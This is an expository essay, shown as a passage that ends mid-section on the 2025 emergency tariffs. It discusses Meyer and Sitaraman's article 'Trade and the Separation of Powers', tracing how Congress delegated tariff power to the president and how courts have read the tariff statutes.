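# Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman's "Trade and the Separation of Powers"

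## How Congress handed trade power to the president

*Trade and the Separation of Powers* (2019) is a law review article by Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman about who controls American trade policy. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce with foreign countries, including tariffs (taxes on imports). Since the 1930s, though, presidents have made most trade decisions, using powers Congress gave them by statute. Meyer and Sitaraman argue that this transfer damaged trade policy and public support for it, and that Congress should take back much of the power.

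Meyer and Sitaraman were both teaching law at Vanderbilt University when the *California Law Review* published the article. Meyer has since moved to Duke, and Duke University's *Timothy Lanier Meyer* page lists several of his later articles on the same theme. Sitaraman is still at Vanderbilt and was previously senior counsel to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Vanderbilt University's *Ganesh Sitaraman* page. They wrote the article in 2018, while President Trump was putting tariffs on solar panels, washing machines, steel, aluminum and a growing list of Chinese goods, none of which needed a vote in Congress. Meyer (2018) had already published a short version of the argument that March, in *The Power to Declare (Trade) War*.

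### Two views of trade

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations" and to "lay and collect Taxes, Duties, Imposts and Excises" (Congressional Research Service, *Congressional and Presidential Authority to Impose Import Tariffs*, 2026). Bills for raising revenue must start in the House of Representatives. Article II makes the president commander in chief and lets him negotiate treaties and appoint and receive ambassadors, but it does not mention commerce or tariffs.

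Meyer and Sitaraman sort the history of American trade policy into two "paradigms", which differ on the policy's goals, its constitutional basis, and the branch of government best suited to make it. Under the domestic economics paradigm, trade policy exists to raise revenue, protect industries and wages, and spread wealth within the country. Its constitutional basis is Article I, and Congress is best suited to make it because members answer to small local constituencies and so represent the country's many economic interests. Under the foreign affairs paradigm, trade policy exists to open foreign markets, reward allies, and punish adversaries. Its constitutional basis is Article II, and the executive branch is best suited to make it because a single president can negotiate without contradiction, use secret intelligence, and act quickly.

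Meyer and Sitaraman separate the question of whether trade is domestic or foreign policy from the debate between protectionism and free trade. Around 1900, for instance, critics called the tariff "the mother of all trusts" because, they argued, it sheltered domestic monopolies from foreign competitors. Their reason for wanting lower tariffs was wholly domestic. A president can also raise a tariff for foreign policy reasons.

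### From tariff schedules to a three-page law

For more than a century Congress set tariffs itself, item by item. In the McKinley Tariff of 1890, the schedule for chemicals, oils and paints alone set duties on borax, camphor, chalk, chloroform and many other goods. Tariffs served mostly domestic purposes. Customs and excise taxes brought in 90 percent of federal revenue in 1880, and over the century politicians used tariffs to pay for roads and canals, protect young industries and keep up factory wages. In 1880 the House resolved that setting tariff rates by treaty, which bypasses the House, would infringe the Constitution. Meyer and Sitaraman acknowledge some exceptions, such as a 1794 statute that let the president embargo shipping, but only while Congress was out of session.

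By the late nineteenth century, members of Congress had begun to distrust the way they set tariffs. Vote-trading and lobbying determined the rates, and letting the executive make some of the decisions looked like a way to get better ones. The McKinley Tariff contained the first delegation of authority over rates (a delegation is a statute that lets the president or an agency exercise a power the Constitution gives to Congress). The law let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides enter duty-free. If the president found that a country exporting them charged "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" duties on American products, he had to suspend the exemption for that country.

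Importers sued, claiming that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892). Congress had written both the condition and the consequence, and the president only had to determine whether the condition held. The Court therefore called him "the mere agent of the law-making department" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service).

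Congress next gave the president a more demanding task in the Fordney-McCumber Tariff of 1922. Its "flexible tariff" let him raise or lower a rate by up to 50 percent to equalize American and foreign production costs, so a 20 percent duty could move anywhere between 10 and 30 percent. Experts were supposed to calculate the cost difference and so keep politics out of the decision. The economists assigned to do this thought it hopeless, because foreign costs were hard to estimate and analyzing markets kept requiring judgment calls. The Supreme Court still upheld the provision in *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), reasoning that Congress had supplied "an intelligible principle" for the president to follow. That test is undemanding if a formula the experts could not apply satisfies it. It is still the test under the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress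 may not hand over its lawmaking power without a standard to guide its use.

Congress last set tariff rates itself in 1930, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Tariff Actions in the 119th Congress* (2025). The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of that year raised the average tariff by about 20 percent. Over the next two years American imports and exports each fell by about 40 percent, other countries retaliated, and politicians widely blamed the Act for the calamities that followed.

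Four years later Congress stopped setting tariffs itself. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which was three pages long, let the president sign agreements with other countries that cut tariffs by up to 50 percent and put the new rates into force by executive order, with no further vote. This time the law included no formula about production costs and no procedure for affected businesses or workers to take part. Some Republicans at the time called the bill a "fascist dictatorship in respect to tariffs". The only serious limit Meyer and Sitaraman find is a sunset clause, which ended the authority on a set date unless Congress renewed it.

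### The Cold War, and what came after

The delegations coincided with a change in constitutional law. In the 1930s and 1940s, the Supreme Court began to treat foreign affairs as a separate field in which presidents have more power and courts review their actions less closely. Meyer and Sitaraman call this foreign affairs exceptionalism. The best-known example is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), where the Court called the president the country's "sole organ" in its dealings with other nations.

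The economy also helped. With Europe and Japan in ruins, the American share of world trade in manufactured goods rose from 17 percent in 1937 to 26 percent in 1954, and even unions supported lower tariffs. Trade also became an instrument of the Cold War. "What is the cold war about?" Senator A. Willis Robertson asked in 1949. "It is over trade." By then, President Truman had brought the United States into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty on lowering trade barriers, using only his authority under the 1934 Act. Congress never approved the agreement or ordered the country to leave it. Each time it renewed the president's authority in the 1950s, it added a sentence saying that it was neither approving nor disapproving the GATT.

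In the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, Congress let the president cut tariffs across whole categories of goods instead of one item at a time. It also tried to take trade policy away from diplomats by creating a Special Trade Representative, now the US Trade Representative, to run negotiations. The act gave the president no authority to negotiate on nontariff barriers, which are rules other than tariffs that impede trade, such as product safety standards. President Johnson negotiated on them anyway, and Congress refused to carry out one of his two agreements, which covered how customs officers value goods. In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress gave later presidents authority to negotiate on nontariff barriers. It also gave them "fast track", a procedure by which Congress votes yes or no on a trade agreement without amending it.

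The 1974 Act did contain one real check, a legislative veto over a few of the president's new powers. It let Congress overturn his decision by a resolution he could not block. For example, if the trade commission recommended protecting an industry and the president refused, both houses together could put the recommendation into effect. The Supreme Court held the legislative veto unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and some scholars date the loss of congressional control from that decision.

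Meyer and Sitaraman think Congress deserves more blame than this explanation gives it. The legislative veto had covered only a handful of powers and never the president's general authority to set tariffs. Congress had made the big transfers of power decades before the Supreme Court struck down the veto in *Chadha* in 1983. It had also passed up chances to act that didn't depend on the veto, for example by leaving statutes alone after courts read them generously in the president's favor. The paper calls this "abdication." That seems right about how presidents got the power, but it explains less well why they kept it. Since *Chadha*, Congress can reverse a president only by passing a new law, which he can veto, so his opponents need two thirds of each house. Meyer and Sitaraman make this point themselves when they discuss the events of 2018.

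Meyer and Sitaraman criticize the period after the Cold War for a different reason. Presidents kept control of trade even though the rivalry that had justified it was over. Trade agreements now aimed to raise total national wealth. That goal does not quite fit the domestic economics paradigm, which focuses on who gains and who loses, and it does not fit the foreign affairs paradigm because it serves no particular aim abroad. Their best example is China's entry in 2001 into the World Trade Organization (WTO), the successor to the GATT. According to the studies they cite, it led to the loss of more American manufacturing jobs than the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s. Congress did not have to vote on the accession itself.

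They also note that many bilateral trade deals contain clauses that give existing partners any better terms the United States later grants to another country. Such clauses make little sense if the deal was a reward for one ally's loyalty.

Meyer and Sitaraman acknowledge that some agreements don't fit the pattern. The first of these deals, with Israel in 1985, was driven entirely by foreign policy, and later ones with Bahrain, Morocco and Oman rewarded governments that had backed the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Trans-Pacific Partnership is a harder case. President Obama signed the twelve-nation agreement in 2016 and defended it as a way for America rather than China to write the rules of trade. Meyer and Sitaraman think foreign policy was by then largely a pretext for trade agreements. Yet they also report the government's own forecast that the deal would add only 0.15 percent to annual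 output after fifteen years, which is what one would expect if the geopolitical motive was sincere.

The Trans-Pacific Partnership never took effect. Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and eventually Hillary Clinton all opposed it in the 2016 campaign. Meyer and Sitaraman see this opposition as a delayed consequence of making trade policy without Congress, which represents local interests.

### Tariffs with conditions attached

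The delegations that matter most today are statutes that let the executive raise tariffs on its own, rather than cut them by agreement. These statutes differ a good deal in what findings they require first and how far they then let the president go.

Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974 covers "safeguards", temporary barriers against a surge of imports. Before the president can impose them, the US International Trade Commission, an agency with up to six commissioners, must find that imports are causing the industry "serious injury". The commission then recommends a remedy, but the president can choose a different one, because his power depends only on the injury finding. In the 2018 solar case, the commission offered tariffs, quotas and import licensing fees as options. Solar installers lobbied the White House against all three, but President Trump chose tariffs of 30 percent.

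Section 301 of the same Act covers unfair practices by foreign governments, which the US Trade Representative investigates. If a country is denying the United States its rights under a trade agreement, the Trade Representative must act, with some exceptions, and the action must be "equivalent in value to the burden" on American commerce (U.S. Code, 2024). If the practice is only "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce, the Trade Representative has discretion, subject to any specific direction from the president. The decision is generally due within 12 months, according to the timetable reproduced on CustomsMobile, a customs-law reference site.

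Meyer and Sitaraman describe Section 301 as a power of the president. Formally, that was true only until 1988, when Congress moved the decision to the Trade Representative, according to the amendment notes on the legal site Counsel Stack. The change makes little practical difference because the Trade Representative works in the Executive Office of the President and takes direction from the president. By August 2018, the Trump administration had used Section 301 to put a 25 percent tariff on $50 billion of Chinese goods, and China had retaliated with a 25 percent tariff on $50 billion of American goods.

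Section 122, also from 1974, lets the president add a duty of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days when "fundamental international payments problems" call for it. Only an act of Congress can extend the duty. The provision dates back to August 1971, when President Nixon declared a national emergency and put a 10 percent surcharge on many imports. Foreigners were then accumulating more dollars than American gold reserves could back, which officials at the time called a balance-of-payments deficit. The surcharge lasted 127 days. Importers sued, Nixon asked for clearer authority, and Congress wrote a statute with roughly the same rate and duration, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) recounts.

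The president can impose duties under Section 122 on his own determination, without an agency investigating first, as the law firm Cadwalader points out in *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs*. But the text of the section in Title 19 of the U.S. Code (2024) limits such duties. They must apply broadly across products, must generally treat countries alike, and may not be used to protect individual industries from competition. The dollar was already floating and the gold problem had largely gone by the time Congress passed the section, which may be one reason no president used it until February 2026.

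### Section 232 and the steel tariffs

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Under Title 19 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce opens an investigation, consults the Secretary of Defense, and reports within 270 days on whether the quantity or circumstances of a product's imports "threaten to impair the national security". If the Secretary of Commerce finds no threat, the process ends, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the Secretary finds one, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do, and another 15 days to act. The deadlines allow up to 375 days from the start of the investigation to the president's action. He must then send Congress his reasons.

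Meyer and Sitaraman object that Congress set no ceiling on the tariff and no limit on how long it lasts, and let the president choose the kind of barrier. The statute also describes national security very broadly. Officials must consider the effect of foreign competition on "the economic welfare of individual domestic industries", along with unemployment, lost government revenue and lost skills, "without excluding other factors". Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that the president may treat virtually anything as relevant to national security.

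Meyer and Sitaraman overstate this slightly. They stop quoting before the end of the sentence, where Congress tells officials to weigh these things in deciding whether a "weakening of our internal economy may impair the national security". So lost jobs in an industry are not themselves a security threat; the Secretary of Commerce and the president have to connect them to national security. But the statute sets no standard for how strong that connection must be.

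In March 2018 President Trump used Section 232 to tax steel imports at 25 percent and aluminum imports at 10 percent. Within months his administration opened investigations of imported cars, car parts and uranium. Trump said openly that the tariffs gave him leverage in trade talks with the European Union, Canada and Mexico, though none of them was an obvious military threat. In August he announced that he would double the rates for Turkey alone, to 50 and 20 percent, partly to secure the release of an American pastor held there, a goal unrelated to whether America could make enough steel for its defense. An appeals court later upheld the increase on Turkish steel.

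The episode mixes Meyer and Sitaraman's two paradigms. The president was protecting domestic industries, a goal their scheme assigns to Congress, with a power whose breadth Congress had justified by citing foreign danger. The president then used the same tariff for a diplomatic purpose.

Congress had little means of stopping the president. In 1980 it added a special disapproval procedure to Section 232, but only for oil. That same year it canceled a presidential oil import fee two months after the proclamation. Section 232 never gave Congress a legislative veto over steel and aluminum that the Supreme Court could strike down, which supports Meyer and Sitaraman's view that *Chadha* matters less than people think.

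Kathleen Claussen, a trade law scholar at Georgetown, gives a somewhat different account in *Trade's Security Exceptionalism* (2020). She traces the special treatment of security in trade law to statutes that later readers misunderstood and detached from their original purposes. On her account, how others later interpreted the power Congress gave away in 1962 matters more than how much it gave away. The two accounts can both be partly true, since loose wording is what allows later readers to depart from a statute's purpose.

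### Emergency powers, and the limits of the article

The remaining two statutes are not really trade laws. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA) in 1917, during the First World War, and the courts eventually accepted it as authority for Nixon's surcharge. Its descendant, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, gives the president broad powers to impose economic sanctions once he declares a national emergency, according to Duke Law's *The Role of Congress When it Comes to Tariffs* (2026). The president makes the emergency finding himself, and no commission has to find an injury or department write a report first. Courts have seldom questioned such findings, according to a report summarized by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That summary predates the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

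Across these laws, Congress tended to include injury tests, time limits and caps on the remedy when it was thinking about commerce, but mostly left them out when it was thinking about national security. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has also remarked on this pattern.

Meyer and Sitaraman say strikingly little about IEEPA, given how much it has mattered since. They mention it in connection with one case, *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, in which the Supreme Court let the president settle American claims against Iran although it found that Congress had not authorized him to. They mention TWEA only when discussing the litigation over Nixon's surcharge. They do not analyze the export control statutes, which let the government restrict what American companies may sell abroad, even though Congress passed a new one, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018. The closest they come is to remark,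 when discussing the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, that imposing or lifting sanctions also regulates foreign commerce.

In *Economic Security and the Separation of Powers*, Claussen and Meyer (2024) add a second cause of presidential power over trade, alongside delegation by Congress. They argue that presidents have recast foreign commerce as a matter of security and, on that basis, claim authority from the Constitution beyond what Congress delegated.

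## Whether Congress or the president should make trade policy

Supporters of presidential control over trade mostly argue that one person can negotiate better than a legislature and that a president answers to the whole country. The first argument goes back to Alexander Hamilton. In Federalist 70, one of the essays written to win support for the Constitution, he argued that "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" come more easily to one man than to a larger group. In Federalist 64, John Jay likewise wrote that treaty negotiations sometimes need "perfect secrecy and immediate dispatch".

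The second claim is more recent. Lawrence Lessig and Cass Sunstein argued in 1994 that a president with a national constituency can counter the influence of factions. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 2001 that a president is likely to consider the preferences of the general public "rather than merely parochial interests". All three were writing about federal agencies in general, but Meyer and Sitaraman show that trade scholars and lawmakers use the same argument.

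Trade scholars also have their own reason for favoring the president, which Nzelibe (2016) describes and then rejects in *The Illusion of the Free-Trade Constitution*. A tariff is worth a great deal to the few firms it protects and costs each consumer very little, so the firms lobby and the consumers don't. Members of Congress look after their local industries and trade votes with one another. The standard example is the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. I.M. Destler, a leading scholar of trade politics, thinks members began handing these decisions to the president in the 1930s largely to protect themselves from the pressure.

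Defenders of the system also argue that Congress kept some of its power over trade. Under fast track, it still votes on agreements about nontariff barriers, though it can't amend them. Harold Koh, later the State Department's legal adviser, is among the scholars who see the 1974 law as Congress reasserting its oversight. Brookings' *Fast Track Trade Promotion Authority* calls fast track "a highly conditional grant of authority" because the president could already negotiate the same agreements without it, and it didn't guarantee their approval. Smith (1991), in *Why Bush Needs the "Fast Track" for Trade Negotiations*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that fast track let presidents strike complex deals without fearing that Congress would unravel them.

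### Meyer and Sitaraman's answer

Meyer and Sitaraman object to giving the president extra power over anything foreign without checking whether the usual reasons for it apply, though they do not claim that trade is wholly domestic. Sitaraman had developed this idea in 2015 with Ingrid Wuerth, a colleague at Vanderbilt. Sitaraman and Wuerth argued that since the end of the Cold War the Supreme Court had begun to treat foreign relations cases like ordinary domestic ones, a change they called "normalization" and thought courts and scholars should embrace.

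No scholar seems to have published a direct reply to the 2019 article. The closest thing is Bradley (2015), *Foreign Relations Law and the Purported Shift Away From "Exceptionalism"*, in which Curtis Bradley of Duke replied to Sitaraman and Wuerth's normalization thesis. Bradley doubted that the shift had happened. The Supreme Court insisted on reviewing the detention of terrorism suspects after 2001, for example, but it also accepted the government's premise that the country was at war. The executive went on holding hundreds of people for years, mostly without trial. Bradley also complained that Sitaraman and Wuerth never explained why the Court would have changed its approach, which made it hard to say whether the trend would survive new struggles with Russia and China.

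These are good objections to a prediction about courts. They weaken the argument about trade less, because it depends on what trade policy requires and on the fact that the Constitution explicitly gives Congress power over foreign commerce.

Meyer and Sitaraman accept that the executive branch knows more about trade than Congress does. But it also knows more about drugs, banking and Medicare payments, and Congress still legislates on those. Members of Congress know more than the executive branch about how a policy will affect particular places. James Madison asked in Federalist 53 how anyone could regulate foreign trade properly without some acquaintance with "the commerce, the ports, the usages" of the different states.

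The comparison with drugs and banking is weaker than it seems. Congress writes the drug laws but leaves the approval of each drug to an agency. By the same reasoning, it could write a general tariff law and let the president set the rates, which is roughly what it has done. But an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and defend the result in court. The Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" under the statute that imposes these requirements, so they largely don't apply to his own tariff decisions.

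Speed matters less than Hamilton's argument suggests, because trade agreements take years. The Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO, ran from 1986 to 1994. Meyer and Sitaraman would rather distinguish emergencies from everything else, since a financial crisis at home can need a faster response than a trade negotiation does. This distinction works well for agreements but less well for retaliation, where a threat is more effective if the president can carry it out quickly.

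The framers disagreed about secrecy. At the Constitutional Convention, Roger Sherman argued that treaties needed too much of it to involve the whole legislature, and his view won. During the ratification debates, a critic of the Constitution writing as the Federal Farmer replied that commercial treaties were different because they rarely need secrecy and they change domestic law. Today the executive keeps draft trade agreements classified until the text is final. The foreign government in the negotiations already has the drafts, so the secrecy mostly keeps them from the American public. Advocates of openness want these shared drafts released, not the negotiators' private notes. This is probably Meyer and Sitaraman's most convincing answer, although a president could publish drafts without giving up any power.

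Meyer and Sitaraman think the argument from the president's national constituency assumes its conclusion. If the national interest means total national wealth, and freer trade raises total wealth, then whoever favors freer trade serves the national interest. But a trade deal can raise total income while closing the factories in one region, and that region has representatives in Congress so that it can object. A small business or union that can't get a hearing at the White House can try any of the 535 members of Congress.

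Economists often argue that the government should sign a trade deal and then help the people it hurts through a separate law. Meyer and Sitaraman reply that the deal's supporters have little reason to bargain once they have it. The deal may also restrict what Congress can do later. In 2017, House Republican leaders dropped a proposed tax on imports partly because it might have broken WTO rules.

Meyer and Sitaraman also doubt that presidents think about the whole nation. A president needs a majority of the electoral college, which he can win with a minority of the popular vote. Interest groups lobby him too, and because there is only one president, access to him is scarce and expensive. The Trans-Pacific Partnership is their main example. The government's 28 advisory committees on the agreement had 566 members, and 480 (85 percent) were corporate executives or industry lobbyists. Committee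 members could read drafts that the public couldn't. The finished agreement had new rules on digital trade and kept a procedure, popular with American companies, that lets foreign investors bring claims against governments.

The figure of 480 comes from a 2015 newspaper column by Representative Rosa DeLauro and Senator Elizabeth Warren, Sitaraman's former boss. Warren was campaigning at the time against the secrecy of the talks. The number of seats also doesn't measure influence. Drug companies, for example, failed to get the twelve years of data protection they wanted for some medicines. And Congress itself created the industry committees in 1974, so it is awkward to cite them as a reason to trust Congress.

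### Fast track

Whether fast track strengthened Congress depends on what one compares it with. Koh's reading makes sense if presidents had previously concluded agreements on their own. They had done so for tariff cuts, and still could after 1974. But before 1974, an agreement on nontariff barriers had to go through Congress like any other bill, open to amendment and delay. Meyer and Sitaraman therefore say that congressional oversight of such agreements peaked just before fast track, which reduced it to a yes-or-no vote.

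They seem right about the sequence, but a yes-or-no vote still gives Congress bargaining power. *Our Trade Law System* (2020), which cites their article, mentions a bipartisan deal in 2007 that set the terms on labor, the environment and intellectual property for American trade agreements. The 2015 renewal of fast track also let the two houses withdraw fast track from an agreement if the president failed to consult them. Nobody found out how well that would work, because the Trans-Pacific Partnership never reached a vote.

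Kathleen Claussen's account in *Trade's Security Exceptionalism* is harder to reconcile with Meyer and Sitaraman's. She finds that Congress kept adding procedural conditions to the president's power to lower trade barriers by agreement, but did almost nothing to control his power to raise them in the name of security. Both accounts can be true, because after 1974 Congress had less say over nontariff agreements than before, but still far more than it had over the 2018 steel tariffs. If Claussen is right, though, fast track is not the most urgent problem to fix.

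Some opponents of fast track say the country never needed it. According to Public Citizen's *Rise and Fall of Fast Track Trade Authority*, Congress delegated no trade authority from 1967 to 1975 or from 1995 to 2002, and the number of trade agreements still grew. That doesn't show whether the largest and most contested agreements would have survived if Congress could have amended them.

Meyer and Sitaraman also use fast track to help explain the 2016 revolt against trade. They argue that it produces more agreements but less public support for them. The timing fits, but they offer little evidence that fast track contributed to the revolt. People who lost their jobs to imports might have been just as angry if Congress had debated every clause. Smoot-Hawley is a partial counterexample, since Congress wrote it with local interests fully represented and it still lost support within a few years.

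### Starting trade wars

Meyer and Sitaraman compare trade wars to shooting wars. In both, the Constitution gives Congress important powers, but presidents usually make the decisions. They think Congress's position is worse in trade, because the president has clearer legal authority to start a trade war and less often needs to respond immediately.

Besides his powers under the tariff statutes, the president controls which cases the United States brings at the WTO. If the United States wins a case and the other country doesn't comply, it can lawfully raise its own trade barriers. When Congress approved the WTO agreements in 1994, it required the president to consult it about cases against the United States but didn't limit which cases he could start. The executive can also open antidumping investigations, which lead to duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices. Companies usually request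 these investigations, but in 2017 the Commerce Department opened one into Chinese aluminum sheet on its own initiative, the first time the government had done so since 1985.

As a result, a trade war faces few "veto points", people or bodies whose refusal would stop it. Meyer and Sitaraman expect this to make trade wars easier to enter and errors of judgment more likely. Trade wars are also expensive. They cite an estimate that the 2002 steel tariffs cost $400,000 a year for each steel job saved. After the 2018 solar tariffs, China opened an investigation into American sorghum, a crop important to President Trump's political base.

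Meyer and Sitaraman concede that whether fewer veto points are desirable depends partly on one's view of the trade war in question. Nzelibe (2006) argues in *The Fable of the Nationalist President and the Parochial Congress* that presidents do find it easier to act than Congress does, but that this helps them serve narrow interests as much as national ones. Veto points can also prolong a trade war. If Congress also had to approve the removal of tariffs, they would be as hard to remove as to impose.

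### Quitting trade agreements

A president who can withdraw from a trade agreement without Congress also has power over what replaces it. Suppose Congress prefers the existing agreement to a revised one, and the revised one to none. If Congress can block withdrawal, it will reject the revision and keep the existing agreement. If the president can credibly threaten to withdraw, Congress can't count on keeping the existing agreement, so it will accept the revision rather than end up with none. President Trump made such threats about the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the agreement with South Korea. But a president who would also hate to have no agreement may be bluffing.

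Meyer and Sitaraman think Congress could forbid the president to withdraw from a trade agreement without its consent. Congress approves these agreements under its own power over foreign commerce, so it can attach conditions. But the laws that put recent agreements into effect lapse by their own terms once the United States is no longer a party, and the agreements themselves let a country leave on six months' notice. Congress presumably knew this, so Meyer and Sitaraman infer that it meant to let the president leave.

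In *Clinton v. New York* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down the line-item veto because it let the president cancel parts of a statute on his own. A president who ends a law by quitting the trade agreement it implements has arguably repealed an entire statute, which raises the same constitutional problem. Courts may be more lenient because foreign affairs are involved. Unlike the line-item veto, a sunset clause ends the whole law, so the president can't keep only the parts of a compromise he likes. But the power to repeal a whole law is at least as great as the power to repeal part of one.

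If the sunset clause is invalid, the president could withdraw from the agreement and still have to carry out the American law that implements it. The law professor Joel Trachtman avoids this strange result by reading the clause to require Congress's consent before withdrawal. Meyer and Sitaraman think his reading contradicts Congress's apparent intent that the law lapse without another vote, but they leave the question open.

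### Would Congress do better?

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that giving local interests better access improves policy. One of Meyer and Sitaraman's own examples suggests the opposite. To show how Congress helps people the executive overlooks, they describe a bill that would help small businesses obtain import duties when they can't afford trade lawyers. However, several members of Congress opposed the president's solar tariffs.

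Local industries can also influence trade policy in other ways. Miler and Allee, in *When Free Traders Become Protectionists*, show that members of Congress may vote for free trade and then work for protection at the US International Trade Commission, where fewer voters are watching. So local interests still have access to policymaking despite delegation, and they can use some of it to seek protection. Public votes on tariffs may also produce less protection than quiet lobbying does, since members seem to want credit for both positions.

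The best defense of Congress is Nzelibe's 2006 article. He argues that individual members may be parochial, but a law needs a majority, and the members in the middle have to satisfy many different places. A House majority can rest on half the voters in half the districts, or about 25 percent of the electorate, and passing the Senate also requires satisfying half the states. A president can also win with about 25 percent of the electorate, drawn from only eleven states. Nzelibe concludes that the median member of Congress often has a broader and deeper constituency than the president. His numbers support "broader" but not "deeper", since the minimum share of the electorate is about the same for both.

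The history of tariffs doesn't support leaving trade policy to presidents either. Before the 1950s, views on trade mostly followed party lines, and Republicans in both branches were the protectionists. Herbert Hoover did almost nothing to oppose Smoot-Hawley. Free-trade Democrats in Congress had tried to take back some delegated tariff power because they didn't trust him with it.

Nzelibe's explanation of the 1934 law is a stronger objection to Meyer and Sitaraman's argument. Congress could change American tariffs but couldn't negotiate foreign ones down, so it had plenty to offer firms that wanted protection and little to offer exporters. Once the president could cut American tariffs in exchange for lower foreign ones, exporters had a reason to lobby for the cuts. If Nzelibe is right, delegation helped create the lobbying that counterbalanced the protectionists, and that lobbying could disappear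 if Congress went back to setting every tariff. Letting presidents negotiate cuts while requiring Congress to vote on increases would avoid much of this problem. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, likewise wants to restrain the president without recreating the conditions that led to Smoot-Hawley.

By 2016, Nzelibe had concluded that no constitutional arrangement reliably produces free trade. Protectionists used delegation in the 1890s, exporters used it in the 1930s, and the parties have since switched positions on trade. He would let interest groups compete over trade policy. Meyer and Sitaraman can accept much of this, because they say the separation of powers isn't supposed to produce any particular trade policy. But they also expect policy made through Congress to last longer, and a history of shifting coalitions does little to support that. More lobbying also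 wouldn't necessarily help consumers, whose interests Nzelibe thinks the 1934 compromise played down.

### Whether Congress wants the power back

Congress may not want to make trade policy. *Congress Empowered the President to Impose Tariffs*, an Amuse on X newsletter essay against one of the 2025 bills to reclaim tariff powers, argues that presidents who use these powers are not usurping them, because Congress has repeatedly chosen to delegate them since 1934. This account of the history is fair, but it is weaker evidence of what Congress wants now, because undoing a president's tariffs takes a supermajority, as The Regulatory Review's *Trade, Economic Security, and Presidential Power* points out.

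Some critics who favor a stronger Congress don't accept this as an excuse. The R Street Institute says Congress complains about the president's trade actions but doesn't try to override them. The Cato Institute blames Congress rather than the courts for executive abuses of the trade laws, and says fixing them will take a braver Congress than the country has had in years. If Destler is right that members gave up tariff-setting to escape pressure from producers, the same motive would keep them from asking for it back. Meyer and Sitaraman explain well why Congress should want this power, but say much less about what would lead its members to seek it.

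After the Supreme Court ruled against the emergency tariffs in February 2026, Duesterberg, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, offered another reason for Congress to act. *Why Congress Should Lead a New Global Trade Bargain* argues that a more assertive Congress would reassure allies that American trade policy will stay consistent. But allies don't vote in congressional elections, so reassuring them gives individual members little reason to take on decisions that will anger some constituents.

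## How courts have read the tariff statutes, and what reforms would change

Even if members of Congress have little reason to take trade policy back, the courts might keep presidents within the limits Congress wrote, but for most of the past fifty years they gave presidents wide latitude. One reason is that Sections 201, 232 and 301 do not expressly provide for judicial review, as *Trade and the Separation of Powers* points out, and the rules that bind federal agencies largely do not apply to the president. An importer can still argue that Congress never granted the power the president used, but it is much harder to win by arguing that he had the power and used it for bad reasons.

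### Fifty years of deference

*United States v. Yoshida International* (1975) arose from President Nixon's 10 percent surcharge on imports. A zipper importer sued for a refund and won in the lower court, but the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals reversed. The Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA) let the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency, and the judges held that charging a duty was one way to do so.

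They also stressed how limited this duty was. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the surcharge never took a rate above what Congress had authorized, and it averaged 4.8 percent after exceptions. Nixon had not cited TWEA when he imposed the surcharge. Government lawyers raised it later, as a defense.

A year after *Yoshida*, the Supreme Court read Section 232 just as generously. President Ford had charged a license fee on imported oil. The challengers argued that a power to "adjust the imports" of a product covered quotas but not fees, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. The justices unanimously reversed in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976). They also rejected a nondelegation challenge, because the president could act only after officials had investigated and found a threat to national security.

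*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) arose from the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran, in which the government agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court found that IEEPA let the president release frozen Iranian assets but not suspend the lawsuits. It upheld the suspension anyway, because Congress had long known that presidents settled such claims and had not objected. On that reasoning, a president can gain power whenever Congress stays silent, so Congress loses more power through the abdication Meyer and Sitaraman describe than it delegates by statute.

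The 2018 steel tariffs led to three important rulings by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for trade cases. In *American Institute for International Steel* (2020), importers argued that Section 232 gives the president lawmaking power without a real standard. Meyer and Sitaraman make a similar complaint, that the president's discretion under it is "virtually unlimited". The Federal Circuit held that *Algonquin* had already settled the question. A trade court judge who had ruled the same way below was plainly unhappy with that result, and asked what would count as an excessive delegation if Section 232 did not.

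In *Transpacific Steel* (2021), the Federal Circuit upheld President Trump's doubling of the tariff on Turkish steel by two votes to one, although he had acted after the statutory deadline and without a new investigation. The court reasoned that a president who acts on time may later adjust his plan. In *PrimeSource* (2023), it applied this reasoning to nails and other products made from steel, which Trump had added to the tariffs in 2020. After these rulings, the deadlines limit the president's first action but do little to limit later ones, so one Commerce Department finding can support tariff increases years later, on goods the department never investigated.

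### The 2026 ruling on emergency tariffs

In early 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on almost every country. The duty on most Canadian and Mexican goods was 25 percent, and the general rate was at least 10 percent. The rates changed quickly. In April he raised one of the two duties on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent and, a day later, to 125 percent. The other duty was 20 percent, so the total on most Chinese goods was 145 percent.

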